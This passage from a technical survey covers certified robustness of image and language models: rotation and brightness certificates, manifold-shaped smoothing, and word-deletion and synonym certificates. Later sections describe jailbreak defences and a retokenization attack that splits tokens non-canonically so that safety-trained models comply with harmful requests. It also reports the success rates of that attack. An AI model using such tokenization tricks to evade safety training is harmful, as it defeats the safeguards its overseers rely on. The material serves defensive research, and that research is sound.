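For rotation, Li and colleagues go back to ordinary pixel noise. They rotate the image to many evenly spaced angles and certify an ℓ2 ball around each rotated copy. They then calculate how far any rotation in between can be from the nearest copy. Suppose every copy gets the same answer with a radius of at least 0.3, and no rotation in the range is more than 0.25 from the nearest copy. The balls then cover every rotation in the range, so all of them get the same answer. To calculate the 0.25, the program checks a finer grid of angles and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound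 the distance at angles between the grid points.

Rotation also moves the corners of the image out of the frame. The method blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, so the certified classifier gets no information from the corners.

### Lines above and below each pixel

Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepG in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*. The method does not use random votes. As the rotation angle changes, each pixel's brightness traces a curve. For each pixel, DeepG places one straight line below the curve and another above it, then passes the region between the lines to bound propagation.

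*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepG finds the lower line. DeepG fits a line under the curve at a sample of angles, computes a Lipschitz constant for the gap between curve and line, and then lowers the line enough that it can't rise above the curve at any angle. Suppose the gap is 0.02 in the middle of an interval 0.2 degrees wide and can change by at most 0.5 per degree. At the ends of the interval the gap could be as low as 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.03, so DeepG lowers the line by 0.03.

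The region between the lines also contains images that no rotation produces, because each pixel can vary within its limits independently of the others. Splitting the range of angles into smaller pieces reduces this excess. For rotations of up to 30 degrees on MNIST, certified accuracy was 86% with 6-degree pieces and 98% with 1-degree pieces. The network's accuracy on the unrotated digits was also 98%. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) instead follows each curve with several line segments, which raises certified accuracy with 6-degree pieces to 91% but takes much longer.

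The 2026 version, Super-DeepG, replaces DeepG's iterative searches with formulas that a graphics card can evaluate for all pixels at once. This cut the time for the 1-degree test from 211 to 0.4 seconds per image.

### Certified ranges

The next table gives Li and colleagues' results on 500 images per dataset. The last two columns show accuracy under attacks that search the same range of changes, first for the certified model and then for an ordinary one. On unaltered images, the ordinary models scored 88.6% on CIFAR-10 and 74.4% on ImageNet.

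| Change | CIFAR-10, proved | ImageNet, proved | ImageNet, certified model attacked | ImageNet, ordinary model attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 87.0% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 82.4% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling ±30% | 58.8% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
| Rotation ±30° with brightness ±20% | 61.4% | 26.8% | 36.8% | 21.2% |

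Certification for brightness changes reduced accuracy only slightly, and the certified model was far more robust than the ordinary one. For scaling on ImageNet, however, the ordinary model did better under attack than the certified one. A developer concerned only with resized photographs would have lost 13 points of measured accuracy to get a proof for 26.4% of them.

Deterministic proofs cover smaller ranges. Super-DeepG certified 65% of 100 CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, while smoothing reached 70.6% for the same range with a different network. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network not specially trained for rotation. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA want to certify networks that find the runway as an aircraft lands, but they leave the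 necessary proofs about an object's location for later work.

### A claim that people can check

The guarantee "right about this photograph at every angle up to 30 degrees" is much easier to understand than "constant within an ℓ2 radius of 1.163". It is also easier to check for validity, because a person can look through rotated copies across the whole range, and little changes between neighbouring angles. No short series of pictures gives the same overview of a norm ball.

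Whether a transformation preserves meaning still depends on the task. Rotating a picture of a frog doesn't change what it shows, but turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, and an arrow on a road sign changes its meaning at a much smaller angle. Similarly, a brightness range of ±40% would be a poor choice for a task that involves telling day from night.

The proof covers the named change only as the program computes it. Tilting a camera rotates the image, but it also brings new parts of the scene into view and may alter the perspective. Combinations need their own proofs, since separate certificates for rotation and brightness don't cover an image that is both rotated and brighter.

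To allow for imprecise transformations, Li and colleagues also certified rotation and brightness changes combined with any further ℓ2 change of up to 0.05. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was then 26.6%. Saving a rotated photograph rounds every colour value to a whole number from 0 to 255. Over the visible circle of a 224 by 224 image, this rounding typically adds up to an ℓ2 distance of about 0.4, well above the allowance. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the saved file, although the model may well classify it correctly.

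### Changes without a formula

Changes such as snowfall or a new hairstyle have no simple formula, but a generative model can be used instead. It turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image, and small steps in the latent vector usually change the image gradually. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, certified classifiers on all the images produced along a line between two latent vectors, for example as an object changes its orientation. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) reorganises the latent space so that moving along one direction changes a single property, such as hairstyle. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) applies randomized smoothing along such directions.

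*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) trains a generator on examples of a change, then uses a verifier to check whether the classifier is correct on every image the generator can produce from a given image and latent codes within a ball. A version of this task, with a generator that slants MNIST digits, became a benchmark in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

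The generator plays the same role as the perceptual metric did earlier. If it can't generate heavy snow, the certificate doesn't cover heavy snow. If it turns a 1 into a 7 while slanting it, the certified set is invalid. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the network used to specify it. Someone can inspect the generator's samples, but these can miss the worst image, as they did with norm balls.

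In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) object that a generator also needs a lot of training data for each kind of change, and they describe the change in words instead. Their method works with models such as CLIP, which convert pictures and captions into embeddings of length 1 and choose the class whose caption embedding has the largest inner product with the picture's embedding.

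Two captions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane in the embedding space. The method rotates the part of the image's embedding that lies in this plane towards the second caption by an angle φ, and leaves the rest unchanged. The difference between two classes' scores then has the form A cos φ + B sin φ + C, so one can solve for the exact angles at which the predicted class changes. In the gyoza example, the prediction switches from gyoza to samosa 77% of the way through the rotation.

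The calculation is exact for embeddings, but to apply it to pictures, Yang and colleagues assume that the inner product with a caption measures how strongly a picture has the property described. The proof does not ensure that a photograph of a more triangular gyoza has an embedding on this path.

### Randomized Manifold Smoothing

In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) assume that natural images lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values. Images similar to x should then show which directions run along the surface, so the method needs neither a named transformation nor a generator.

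The method finds the 500 training images nearest to x in ℓ2 distance. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these neighbours vary most, then the direction perpendicular to it in which they vary most, and so on. If the neighbours have variance λ along a direction, the method adds noise with standard deviation σ√λ along it, so it adds none in directions where the neighbours don't vary.

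Dividing the coordinate along each direction by its √λ makes the noise equally strong in all directions, so the usual smoothing formula gives a radius r in these rescaled units. In the original pixel units, the certified ball becomes an ellipsoid that extends r√λ along each direction. For example, if the neighbours' standard deviation √λ is 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, and r = 0.75, the ellipsoid extends 1.5 in the first and 0.375 in the second.

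Niazi and colleagues compared this shaped noise with ordinary smoothing on several tasks. One network classifies faces in the CelebA collection as smiling or not. Another labels each pixel of a face as hair, lips and so on. A third classifies ImageNet photographs from a list of concept scores. For the third, they added the noise to the scores. The table shows certified accuracy.

| σ | Smiles, ordinary | Smiles, shaped | Face regions, ordinary | Face regions, shaped | ImageNet concepts, ordinary | ImageNet concepts, shaped |
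|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93% | 92% | 94.3% | 95.1% | 67.1% | 68.1% |
| 0.10 | 72% | 92% | 90.5% | 94.0% | 45.8% | 68.6% |
| 0.50 | 45% | 92% | 26.9% | 84.3% | 0.0% | 63.8% |
| 1.00 | 45% | 86% | 27.0% | 67.8% | 0.0% | 47.2% |

The network scores 45% under heavy ordinary noise because it labels every face "no smile", which is correct for 45 of the 100 test faces. With shaped noise, its certified predictions still include both "smile" and "no smile".

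### Equal σ, unequal noise

The two methods add very different amounts of noise at the same σ. At σ = 1 on the CelebA faces, the ordinary noise has a typical ℓ2 length of 388, while the shaped noise averages 60.5. Niazi and colleagues note this difference and ran two further comparisons on the smile task. In one, they reduced the ordinary noise to the same length as the shaped noise. In the other, they also restricted it to the directions found from the neighbours, but made it equally strong in each.

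| σ | Ordinary | Same length, all directions | Same length, neighbours' directions | Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 72% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 45% | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| 1.00 | 45% | 47% | 82% | 86% |
| 2.00 | 45% | 45% | 69% | 72% |

At σ = 0.1, the whole advantage in the first table came from adding less noise. At σ = 1, most of it came from leaving out the other directions. Scaling the noise to the neighbours' variation added four percentage points, or four of the 100 faces.

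The comparison also favours shaped noise because Niazi and colleagues skipped the training on noisy images that developers normally do before ordinary smoothing. They wanted to isolate the effect of the noise's shape, but a network trained for ordinary noise would probably have performed better.

Higher certified accuracy doesn't make the shaped certificate stronger overall, because the two certificates cover different sets of inputs. With noise of the same length at σ = 1, ordinary smoothing can certify a radius of at most about 0.23, but in all 150,528 directions of the image. The largest shaped ellipsoid extends about 4 in a typical one of its 499 directions and not at all in the image's other directions.

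### What the ellipsoid contains

The ellipsoid is flat in almost every direction, so hardly any real alteration of a photograph stays inside it. Random sensor noise, for example, would stay inside only if it were an exact combination of differences among the 500 neighbours. Niazi and colleagues accept this because they want robustness to natural variation, not arbitrary noise. They also prove that, with enough close neighbours, the estimated ellipsoid approaches the ideal one for a smooth data surface. But the surface in their proof can curve away from the flat ellipsoid, so even natural variations along the surface generally fall slightly outside the ellipsoid.

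The number of noisy copies also limits the radius, as in ordinary smoothing. The main experiments use 100 copies and a failure probability of 0.001, so even a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of only 0.001^(1/100), or 0.933, and a radius of at most 1.5σ. The paper reports that using up to 1,000 copies extends the radii and preserves the advantage in certified accuracy. By the same formula, 1,000 copies raise the limit to about 2.5σ.

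One can compare this limit with real differences between the neighbours. The rescaling puts all 500 neighbours at the same distance from one another, provided that none is an exact blend of the others. The distance between the average of n₁ neighbours and the average of n₂ different ones is then

√(499 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

Two individual neighbours are therefore 31.6 apart. At σ = 1, the radius is at most 1.5, so the ellipsoid covers less than 5% of the distance between two similar natural faces.

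Group averages are much closer together. If 250 of the neighbours smile and 250 don't, the formula gives a distance of 2.0 between the average smiling and unsmiling faces. The average certified radius for the smile task at σ = 1 is about 1.16, so a typical ellipsoid would include the original face with more than half of the difference between those averages added or subtracted. That could be enough to change the right answer for some faces.

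The method doesn't guard against this, because it chooses neighbours without using their labels. Niazi and colleagues list "altered smiles" and opened or closed mouths among the variations that the shaped noise produces, and treat these as a sign that the noise is meaningful. These variations would be harmless for a network that recognises hair colour, but this network detects smiles. If the noise removes the smile from many copies, a network that classifies those copies correctly will split its vote and may lose its certificate, while one that still labels them as smiling keeps it. The paper's other example, a lesion in an X-ray that becomes slightly larger or smaller, raises the same problem wherever the diagnosis depends on size.

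Most of the noisy copies lie far outside the ellipsoid, so altered smiles among them don't prove that the certified set is invalid. Testing its validity would require showing people images from the edge of the ellipsoid and asking whether the person pictured is smiling. The paper reports no such test.

### Noise that depends on the input

A separate difficulty is that each input has its own neighbours, and therefore its own noise. The certificate for ordinary smoothing compares two votes that use the same noise distribution, but here the vote on an altered image z uses a different distribution from the vote on x.

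In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) studied the simplest case, in which only the noise level σ varies. They found that earlier methods of this kind lacked valid proofs, and that small differences in σ matter a great deal in high dimensions. For an image of ImageNet size, the length of the random noise varies by only about 0.2% between noisy copies. A base classifier could use that length to distinguish two noise levels that differ by 1%, and answer differently for each. If the base classifier gives the same answer on 99% of noisy copies, no certificate is possible at roughly this image size when one σ is less than 99.5% of the other. For CIFAR-10, the limit is 96.1%.

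Súkeník and colleagues also give a valid method in which σ changes very slowly, but *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that it brought no notable gain in certified accuracy. Sun, Mao and Vechev give another valid method, which keeps σ constant around each input by smoothing the model that chooses σ.

Niazi and colleagues cite this work and respond by keeping the noise fixed at what was computed for x. Their certificate proves that the vote stays the same when the input moves from x to z under that fixed noise. It doesn't cover a system that receives z and votes with noise computed from z's own neighbours.

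The two procedures agree if z has the same 500 neighbours as x. Otherwise the noise around z generally lies in a different flat slice of the image space. Almost none of the copies of z then fall in the slice sampled for the vote on x, so even a unanimous vote on x proves nothing about the answer for z.

This matters most when someone may have tampered with the input. Wong and Kolter's defence, which declines to answer whenever certification fails, relies on distance being the same in both directions. Here the ellipsoid around z differs from the one around x, and x may lie outside both z's ellipsoid and its slice. The certificate is more useful to someone who already has the original, such as a hospital checking how stable a network's answer is for a scan it has just taken. Even then, the method depends on inputs that are close in ℓ2 distance being sensible neighbours. Niazi and colleagues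 say this is more plausible for aligned faces than for ordinary photographs, in which the same object can appear anywhere in the frame.

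## Balls drawn around words and tokens

Deleting "not" from "I would not recommend this restaurant" turns a complaint into a recommendation with one word edit. "My advice is to eat somewhere else" gives the same verdict as the original but shares no words with it, so changing one into the other takes seven edits. An edit-distance ball around the original therefore needs a radius of at least 7 to include the paraphrase. But if the task is to classify reviews as positive or negative, a valid ball must exclude the version without "not", so its radius must be below 1. Since edits come in whole numbers, such a ball contains only the original sentence.

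A small edit is less likely to change the meaning of a longer text. If a 130-word review complains about the food, the service and the bill, deleting one "not" seldom makes the review positive overall. The largest valid radius depends on how often a text repeats its point, much as it depended on the size and contrast of the object in an image.

### What the certified set contains

The strictest kind of text certificate covers synonym substitution. The developer lists acceptable replacements for each word, and the certified set contains every combination of them. A sentence of 20 words with four replacements each has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. The set excludes the deletion of "not" and most paraphrases, which change the order and number of words. Whether the versions in the set keep the original meaning depends on the list. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example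 of an airline whose response to delayed flights was "thoughtful". Replacing that word with "polite" can change a language model's reading from positive to negative. The paper presents this as an error by the model, but "polite" is fainter praise, and some readers might also find the new sentence negative.

Masking methods are a form of randomized smoothing that replaces random words with a blank. The certificate limits how many words may change but not what replaces them, so the ball of radius 1 around the restaurant review includes "I would gladly recommend this restaurant". Edit-distance certificates also allow insertions and deletions.

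The effect of a word change on meaning can also depend on something outside the text. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) study safety filters for pictures with text, where each part may be harmless alone but harmful in combination. The same swapped word can be innocent with one picture and hateful with another. They certify the filter's joint decision against a limited number of token changes combined with an ℓ2-bounded change to the picture. They also show that separate certificates for the text and the picture are not enough to certify both together.

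### Certifying edits by deleting words

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies robustness to edits using randomized smoothing with deletions as the noise. The classifier deletes each word in each copy of the input with probability ψ, then takes a vote over the predictions for the copies.

Although the noise only deletes words, the certificate also covers insertions and substitutions. Suppose an attacker replaces r words. With probability ψʳ, the random deletions remove all r of them, and what remains could equally have come from the original. At worst, every copy that still contains a replaced word changes class. If the winning class had a share p of the vote on the original, its share on the altered text is therefore at least

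p − (1 − ψʳ).

With ψ = 0.9 and p = 0.8, three substitutions leave at least 0.8 − 0.271 = 0.529, which is a majority. With four, the bound falls to 0.456. The same reasoning gives at least 0.583 after three insertions and 0.726 after three deletions, and mixtures of the three kinds of edit also stay above 0.529. The certified radius is therefore 3. Even a unanimous vote can't certify more than six edits at this deletion rate, because 0.9⁷ is below one half.

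Earlier versions of the method used one deletion rate for all texts. Huang and colleagues raise the rate for long texts, which can still be classified after losing more words. For Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, which average 134 words, their rule deletes 90% of the words in a short review and leaves about 13 words of a longer one. For a 400-word review, the deletion rate is 96.75%, which raises the maximum number of certified substitutions from 6 to 20.

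Adding a word changes the deletion rate, so the votes on the original and altered texts use different noise, as in the image method of Niazi and colleagues. Their certificate doesn't cover that difference, but the AdaptDel proof does, so its certificate applies to the system as it would actually run. A copy that both texts can produce has a different probability under each rate, and the ratio of those probabilities depends only on how many words the copy keeps. The proof assumes that the winning class got its votes from the copies whose probability falls most, and checks whether that class would still win on the altered text. Because the rate depends only on length, the certifier can go through the possible numbers of insertions, deletions and substitutions without listing the altered texts.

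The next table gives results on the Yelp reviews, where the task is to predict a rating from one to five stars. Wrong predictions again count as zero in the mean radius.

| Method | Accuracy | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 69.25% | none |
| Masking 90% of words | 57.15% | 0.61 substitutions |
| Deleting 90% of words | 58.57% | 0.75 edits |
| AdaptDel | 56.98% | 0.99 edits |

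AdaptDel lowers accuracy by about 12 points, and among the reviews it classifies correctly, the average radius is about 1.7 words. Huang and colleagues also count the texts inside each ball, and report that on some data their methods increase the median count by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 134-word review has about 6.7 million versions that differ by one substitution, and each further edit multiplies that number by millions. An increase of 30 orders of magnitude therefore corresponds to only four or five more edits, and nearly all the added texts are ungrammatical.

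The paper calls edit distance "still a syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. The deletions also affect how the classifier treats meaning. At a deletion rate of 90%, "not" is missing from nine copies in ten, and those copies are the same as if the author had never written it, so deleting the word from the review can shift the vote by only about ten percentage points. "Not" and "recommend" survive together in only one copy in a hundred. The smoothed classifier is stable partly because no single word can influence it much. This is harmless in a long, repetitive review but causes an invariance failure in a short one whose meaning depends on a single word. The digit classifier that erased faint strokes was stable for a similar reason.

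### A certificate for the filtered text

Wang and colleagues want their certificate to concern meaning, and describe their method as preserving only changes that are consistent with the meaning of the original. It has four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance, and the program keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones.
2. The program makes 1,000 copies of this shortened text and replaces randomly chosen words with near-synonyms. These come mainly from WordNet, a database of word meanings, with additions from embeddings and specialist word lists. A second language model, BERT, scores how similar each copy is to the original, and the program drops those below a threshold.
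3. A clustering program groups the remaining copies by their embeddings and keeps only the largest group.
4. The model being certified classifies the copies in that group, and the program computes a radius from the vote.

The radius is the number of words that may change in the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text, before the language model ranks its words. Changing one word can change which words rank as important, so two inputs that differ by one word may differ by several after the filter. A radius of 1 for the shortened text therefore doesn't guarantee stability under one edit to the full text. Also, if the filter drops "not", the certificate applies to a sentence with the opposite meaning.

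The proof itself resembles the one for deletion. If a text has n words, each copy keeps s of them unchanged, and an attacker changes d words, the chance that a copy keeps at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(n−d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. The proof reasons that a copy which keeps none of the changed words is the same for both texts. That would be true if the program filled each gap by looking only at the visible words. But a synonym search has to start from the word it replaces. If an attacker changed "thoughtful" to "rude", the program would fill that gap with a synonym of "thoughtful" in one text and a synonym of "rude" in the other, so the copies would differ even where the proof treats them as identical.

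The clustering step causes another problem. The bound applies to a vote among all the copies, but the program computes the radius from the vote in the largest group. The bound doesn't account for the possibility that an altered text produces a different largest group.

Wang and colleagues also multiply Δ by a factor γ, which represents how often the model's answer changes when a copy keeps a changed word. They define γ as the worst case over all possible changes, but in practice they replace it with the winning class's share of the vote on the original text. This assumes that whether a copy keeps the attacked words does not affect its prediction. Suppose a text has 20 words, each copy keeps 4, and the winning class in a two-class task has 80% of the vote. With γ = 1, the winning class is guaranteed at least 60% of the vote after one word changes but only 43% after two, so the radius is 1.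 With γ = 0.8, it is guaranteed 50.5% after two words change, doubling the radius to 2. The assumption is least plausible for the words an attacker would choose, because the prediction depends on them.

The importance ranking, the synonym sources, the similarity threshold and the choice of the largest group all depend on judgments about meaning. Each judgment comes from a language model or a database, and the paper reports no human checks.

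One of the tasks shows why such a check is needed. Wang and colleagues certified GPT-3.5 on film reviews, news topics and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the average radius was 1.16 words. Their definition of the radius covers every change of that many words. If a shortened problem contains "3 apples", a radius of 1 also covers "5 apples", and a sound certificate would prove that the model gives the same answer to both. Restricting the certified set to synonyms would prevent a 3 from becoming a 5, but the validity of the set would then depend on an unchecked list of synonyms.

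The method makes models somewhat harder to attack in practice. On film reviews, an attack that changes words and characters succeeded 41.3% of the time against the method, compared with 52.3% against plain masking. This improvement does not depend on the proof.

### Counting only the tokens that may change

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, divide a chatbot's input into structural tokens, which are the application's own instructions and formatting marks, and semantic tokens, which make up the user's request. They assume that an attacker can't alter the structural tokens. Their "semantic" distance between two inputs is the number of positions at which the semantic tokens differ.

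This distance does not depend on what the tokens mean. "How do I commit fraud?" and "How do I report fraud?" differ in one word, and a good chatbot should refuse only the first. If each of the two verbs is one token, a certified refusal of the first question with radius 1 proves that the chatbot also refuses the second. Because the proof does not depend on meaning, a human judge had nothing to check, and the paper reports no test of whether requests inside its balls stay harmful.

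The structural assumption is reasonable when an application builds the input and users can't imitate its formatting marks. However, the paper's description of the attacker includes insertions and deletions, while the distance used in the proof compares two inputs position by position, so the proof covers only substitutions. Inserting one token at the start of a request shifts all the later ones, and each shifted position can count as a change.

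The method hides a random selection of the semantic tokens from the model and takes a vote over many selections. It also trains the model to recognise harmful requests from what remains. Let ρ be the probability that a selection hides every altered token. Under the theorem, the answer is stable if the winner's lead over the runner-up is greater than 1 − 2ρ, but the proof requires a lead greater than 2 − 2ρ, a much stricter condition.

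This difference determines whether the main results have any support. In the setting the paper recommends, the model receives 70% of the semantic tokens, so a single altered token stays hidden with probability ρ = 0.3. The theorem as stated requires a lead of 0.4, but the proof requires a lead of 1.4, which is impossible because no lead can exceed 1. Under the proof's condition, this setting therefore can't certify even one edit.

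The reported radii exceed what even the more generous condition allows. At 70% visibility, ρ is at most 0.3ʳ after r changes. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of about 0.99993 on the winning class's share, which is enough to certify seven changes but not eight. The paper reports an average radius of 14.6 tokens in its main comparison and a median of 8 in another table.

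The proof's condition can be met when far fewer tokens are visible to the model. With 90% hidden, it allows up to six changes, the same maximum as for deleting 90% of words. In the paper's test at that setting, accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell to 34.2%, from about 68% with most tokens visible.

The error doesn't affect the measured attack results. Cheng and colleagues report that one automated attack succeeded 84.2% of the time against the original model and 1.2% of the time with their defence. These results are evidence about that attack but don't guarantee robustness to others.

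### Do synonym attacks keep the meaning?

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether two leading attacks that swap words for synonyms preserve meaning. The researchers found that the altered texts often meant something else, and that the changes introduced grammatical errors in 38% of cases. They then tightened the attacks' similarity thresholds until the results matched people's judgments, which lowered the success rate by more than 70 percentage points.

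In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimated that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. They reached this estimate by combining people's ratings of individual word swaps with a probability calculation for whole texts.

These figures are so high partly because small shifts add up. If each swap has a 95% chance of being acceptable, the chance that all ten swaps in a text are acceptable is about 60%. A synonym certificate covers every combination of swaps, including the worst. The two studies concern attacks, not certificates, but a certified set built from the same kind of synonym list has the same problem.

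A change in meaning doesn't always change the label, however. Replacing "restaurant" with "canteen" alters what a review says but leaves it just as unfavourable. A ball can therefore be valid for a review classifier even if people would reject many of the texts in it as paraphrases. These studies weaken the claim that synonym balls preserve meaning more than the claim that the balls are valid for a coarse task. Testing validity would require asking people to label the altered texts, as Tramèr and colleagues did with digits.

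The trade-off between sensitivity and invariance failures found with digits also appears in text. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call models prone to sensitivity failures fickle and models prone to invariance failures obstinate. They studied two tasks in which small words matter a great deal: deciding whether one sentence follows from another and whether two sentences are paraphrases. Standard adversarial training against fickleness could make models more obstinate. To reduce both failures, they train the model on both kinds of change, moving the embeddings of texts with the same meaning together and those with different meanings apart.

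### The same text in different tokens

Splitting a text into different tokens leaves the text itself unchanged, so nobody has to judge whether its meaning has changed. A tokenizer normally splits a text in one fixed way, called the canonical tokenization, but its vocabulary usually allows others. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* with the word "revolution" and a vocabulary that contains the whole word, the pieces "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", and all single letters. The canonical tokenization is the single token "revolution", but the word can also be split into those four pieces or into its ten letters.

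This small vocabulary allows nine tokenizations of the word. A text of 20 such words would have 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹. They all decode to the same characters, so they have the same true label for any task defined on the text. A ball of alternative tokenizations is therefore valid at any radius, unlike every other ball discussed so far.

Language models are trained almost entirely on canonical tokenizations, so little in their training would make them treat different tokenizations of the same text alike. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) measured the effect of the smallest change, splitting one token into two, on OLMo-2-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. They tested all 526 such splits in twenty sentences. For each split, they recorded the change in the negative log probability of a fixed continuation,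 measured in nats. An increase of 0.11 nats means that the continuation became about 10% less likely.

That was the median effect, and 39.2% of the splits made the continuation more likely. The largest effect was 4.02 nats, meaning splitting one token made the continuation about 56 times less likely. Among the splits that lowered the probability, the top tenth accounted for a third of the total effect. A test on a few random splits would probably have missed the worst ones, much as adding random noise seldom produces an adversarial example.

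Wolf and colleagues also followed sixteen of the sentences through up to 20 successive splits. The continuation became less likely in all sixteen as splits accumulated, but by different amounts. In nine sentences, each further split reduced the likelihood more than the last, and in four it reduced it less. No single number of splits is therefore equally safe for all texts.

The loss in accuracy depends on the model and the task. Steger and colleagues report that random tokenizations reduced the accuracy of a small Llama model trained only on canonical ones by 29.8%. A larger, eight-billion-parameter Llama model lost 11.5 points on a game about the letters in words, but only 1.2 to 5.2 points on six general tests of reasoning and common sense.

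Safety training is more fragile, since a model that refuses a harmful request may comply when the same request is tokenized differently. Wolf and colleagues looked for the cause in OLMo's internal activity, using a simple classifier trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It recognised every harmful request in its canonical tokenization but only 31.7% of those with a tokenization chosen by an attacker. The accuracy of a second classifier, which identified a request's topic, fell less, from 76.2% to 58.7%, and random tokenizations with equally many splits lowered it just as much. The attack thus suppressed the signal linked to refusal but left much of the information about the topic.

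### Training for consistency

To fix this, Wolf and colleagues train a copy of the model to respond to randomly split prompts as the original responds to canonical ones, keeping the answers in canonical form. They prove that randomizing only the prompts doesn't raise the lowest loss a model can reach, because the right continuation depends on the prompt's text, not on how it was tokenized. If the training also split the answers randomly, the model would have to learn to produce non-canonical tokens, and in one experiment these made up 42% of its output.

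The table shows how often the attack succeeded before and after this training, and the change in accuracy on three standard tests. MMLU consists of general-knowledge questions, and IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0% | 0.5% | −2.4 points | −7.5 | −21.6 |
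| OLMo-2-7B | 40.0% | 2.8% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| gemma-3-4b | 38.5% | 9.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |

The training removed most of the weakness in all three models, but the two smaller ones lost more than 20 points on instruction following. Those two models lost less with a variant that matches the model's internal vectors instead of its output probabilities. With this variant, gemma lost 1.1 points on MMLU and 13.7 on IFEval, and the attack success rate was the same, at 9.5%.

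The absolute success rates are probably too high, because another language model was used to label responses as harmful. When a person checked 56 responses from an earlier round that this model had labeled unsafe, only 39 were harmful answers to the request. Rates from a second automatic judge were lower throughout but still showed a large improvement from consistency training.

Training OLMo on only harmless prompts did not teach it to refuse consistently across tokenizations. The attack still succeeded 31.5% of the time, even though it used the same kind of tokenizations as the training.

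None of this is a certificate. One could prove stability under single splits by trying them all, since a sentence has only a few dozen, but combinations of splits soon become too numerous to try. A proof covering all combinations would establish, with no doubt about validity, that the model's output doesn't depend on how its input was split.

A guarantee that covers only different tokenizations of the same text would cover few of the changes people usually care about. A typing error, a synonym or a reworded question changes the text, so the guarantee wouldn't apply. Sensitivity to tokenization matters for models that people run themselves and for services that accept token numbers directly. Someone who types a message into a chatbot can't choose its tokens, because the tokenizer always produces the canonical ones.

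The robustness does not always carry over to such changes, so it has to be tested separately. OLMo's training made it much more robust to random misspellings. With eight characters replaced, the untrained model gave unsafe responses to 19.5% of harmful prompts, while the trained versions did so for at most 1%. For an attack that adds text to the prompt, training lowered the success rate against Llama from 41.0% to 22.5%, but raised it against gemma from 46.5% to 73.5% and against OLMo from 65.5% to 81.6%.

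## Balls drawn around embedding vectors

Bound propagation needs inputs that can vary continuously, but text is discrete. Verifiers of language models therefore usually certify a ball around the token embeddings. The certificate covers the vectors in that ball, so it applies to another text only if the ball contains that text's embeddings.

### Texts inside the ball

Suppose a prompt has n tokens t₁ to tₙ, and E(t) is the embedding of token t. The ball of radius ε around the prompt contains every list of n vectors in which the i-th vector lies within ε of E(tᵢ). Another text belongs to the ball only if it has n tokens and each token's embedding lies within ε of the embedding of the original token in the same position. Everything else in the ball is a list of vectors that no text produces.

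One can count the texts by counting neighbours. If the token in position i has mᵢ other tokens within ε, the ball contains

(1 + m₁)(1 + m₂)…(1 + mₙ)

texts. With no neighbours anywhere, the product is 1, and the only text in the ball is the original prompt. If each of 20 tokens has three neighbours, the product is 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. The ball itself grows smoothly with the radius, but the number of texts in it stays at one until the radius reaches the nearest token and can then rise very quickly.

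A ball around a text's embedding vectors can include only texts with the same number of tokens, even if its radius ε is infinite. Adding "please" to a request usually changes the number of tokens, so the new request is outside the ball.

### The distance to the next token

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used certified ℓ∞ radii of 0.001 to 0.002 in BERT-tiny, a very small language model. They report these radii as 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest token swap. That swap is therefore about 0.03 away, so each ball contains only the original text.

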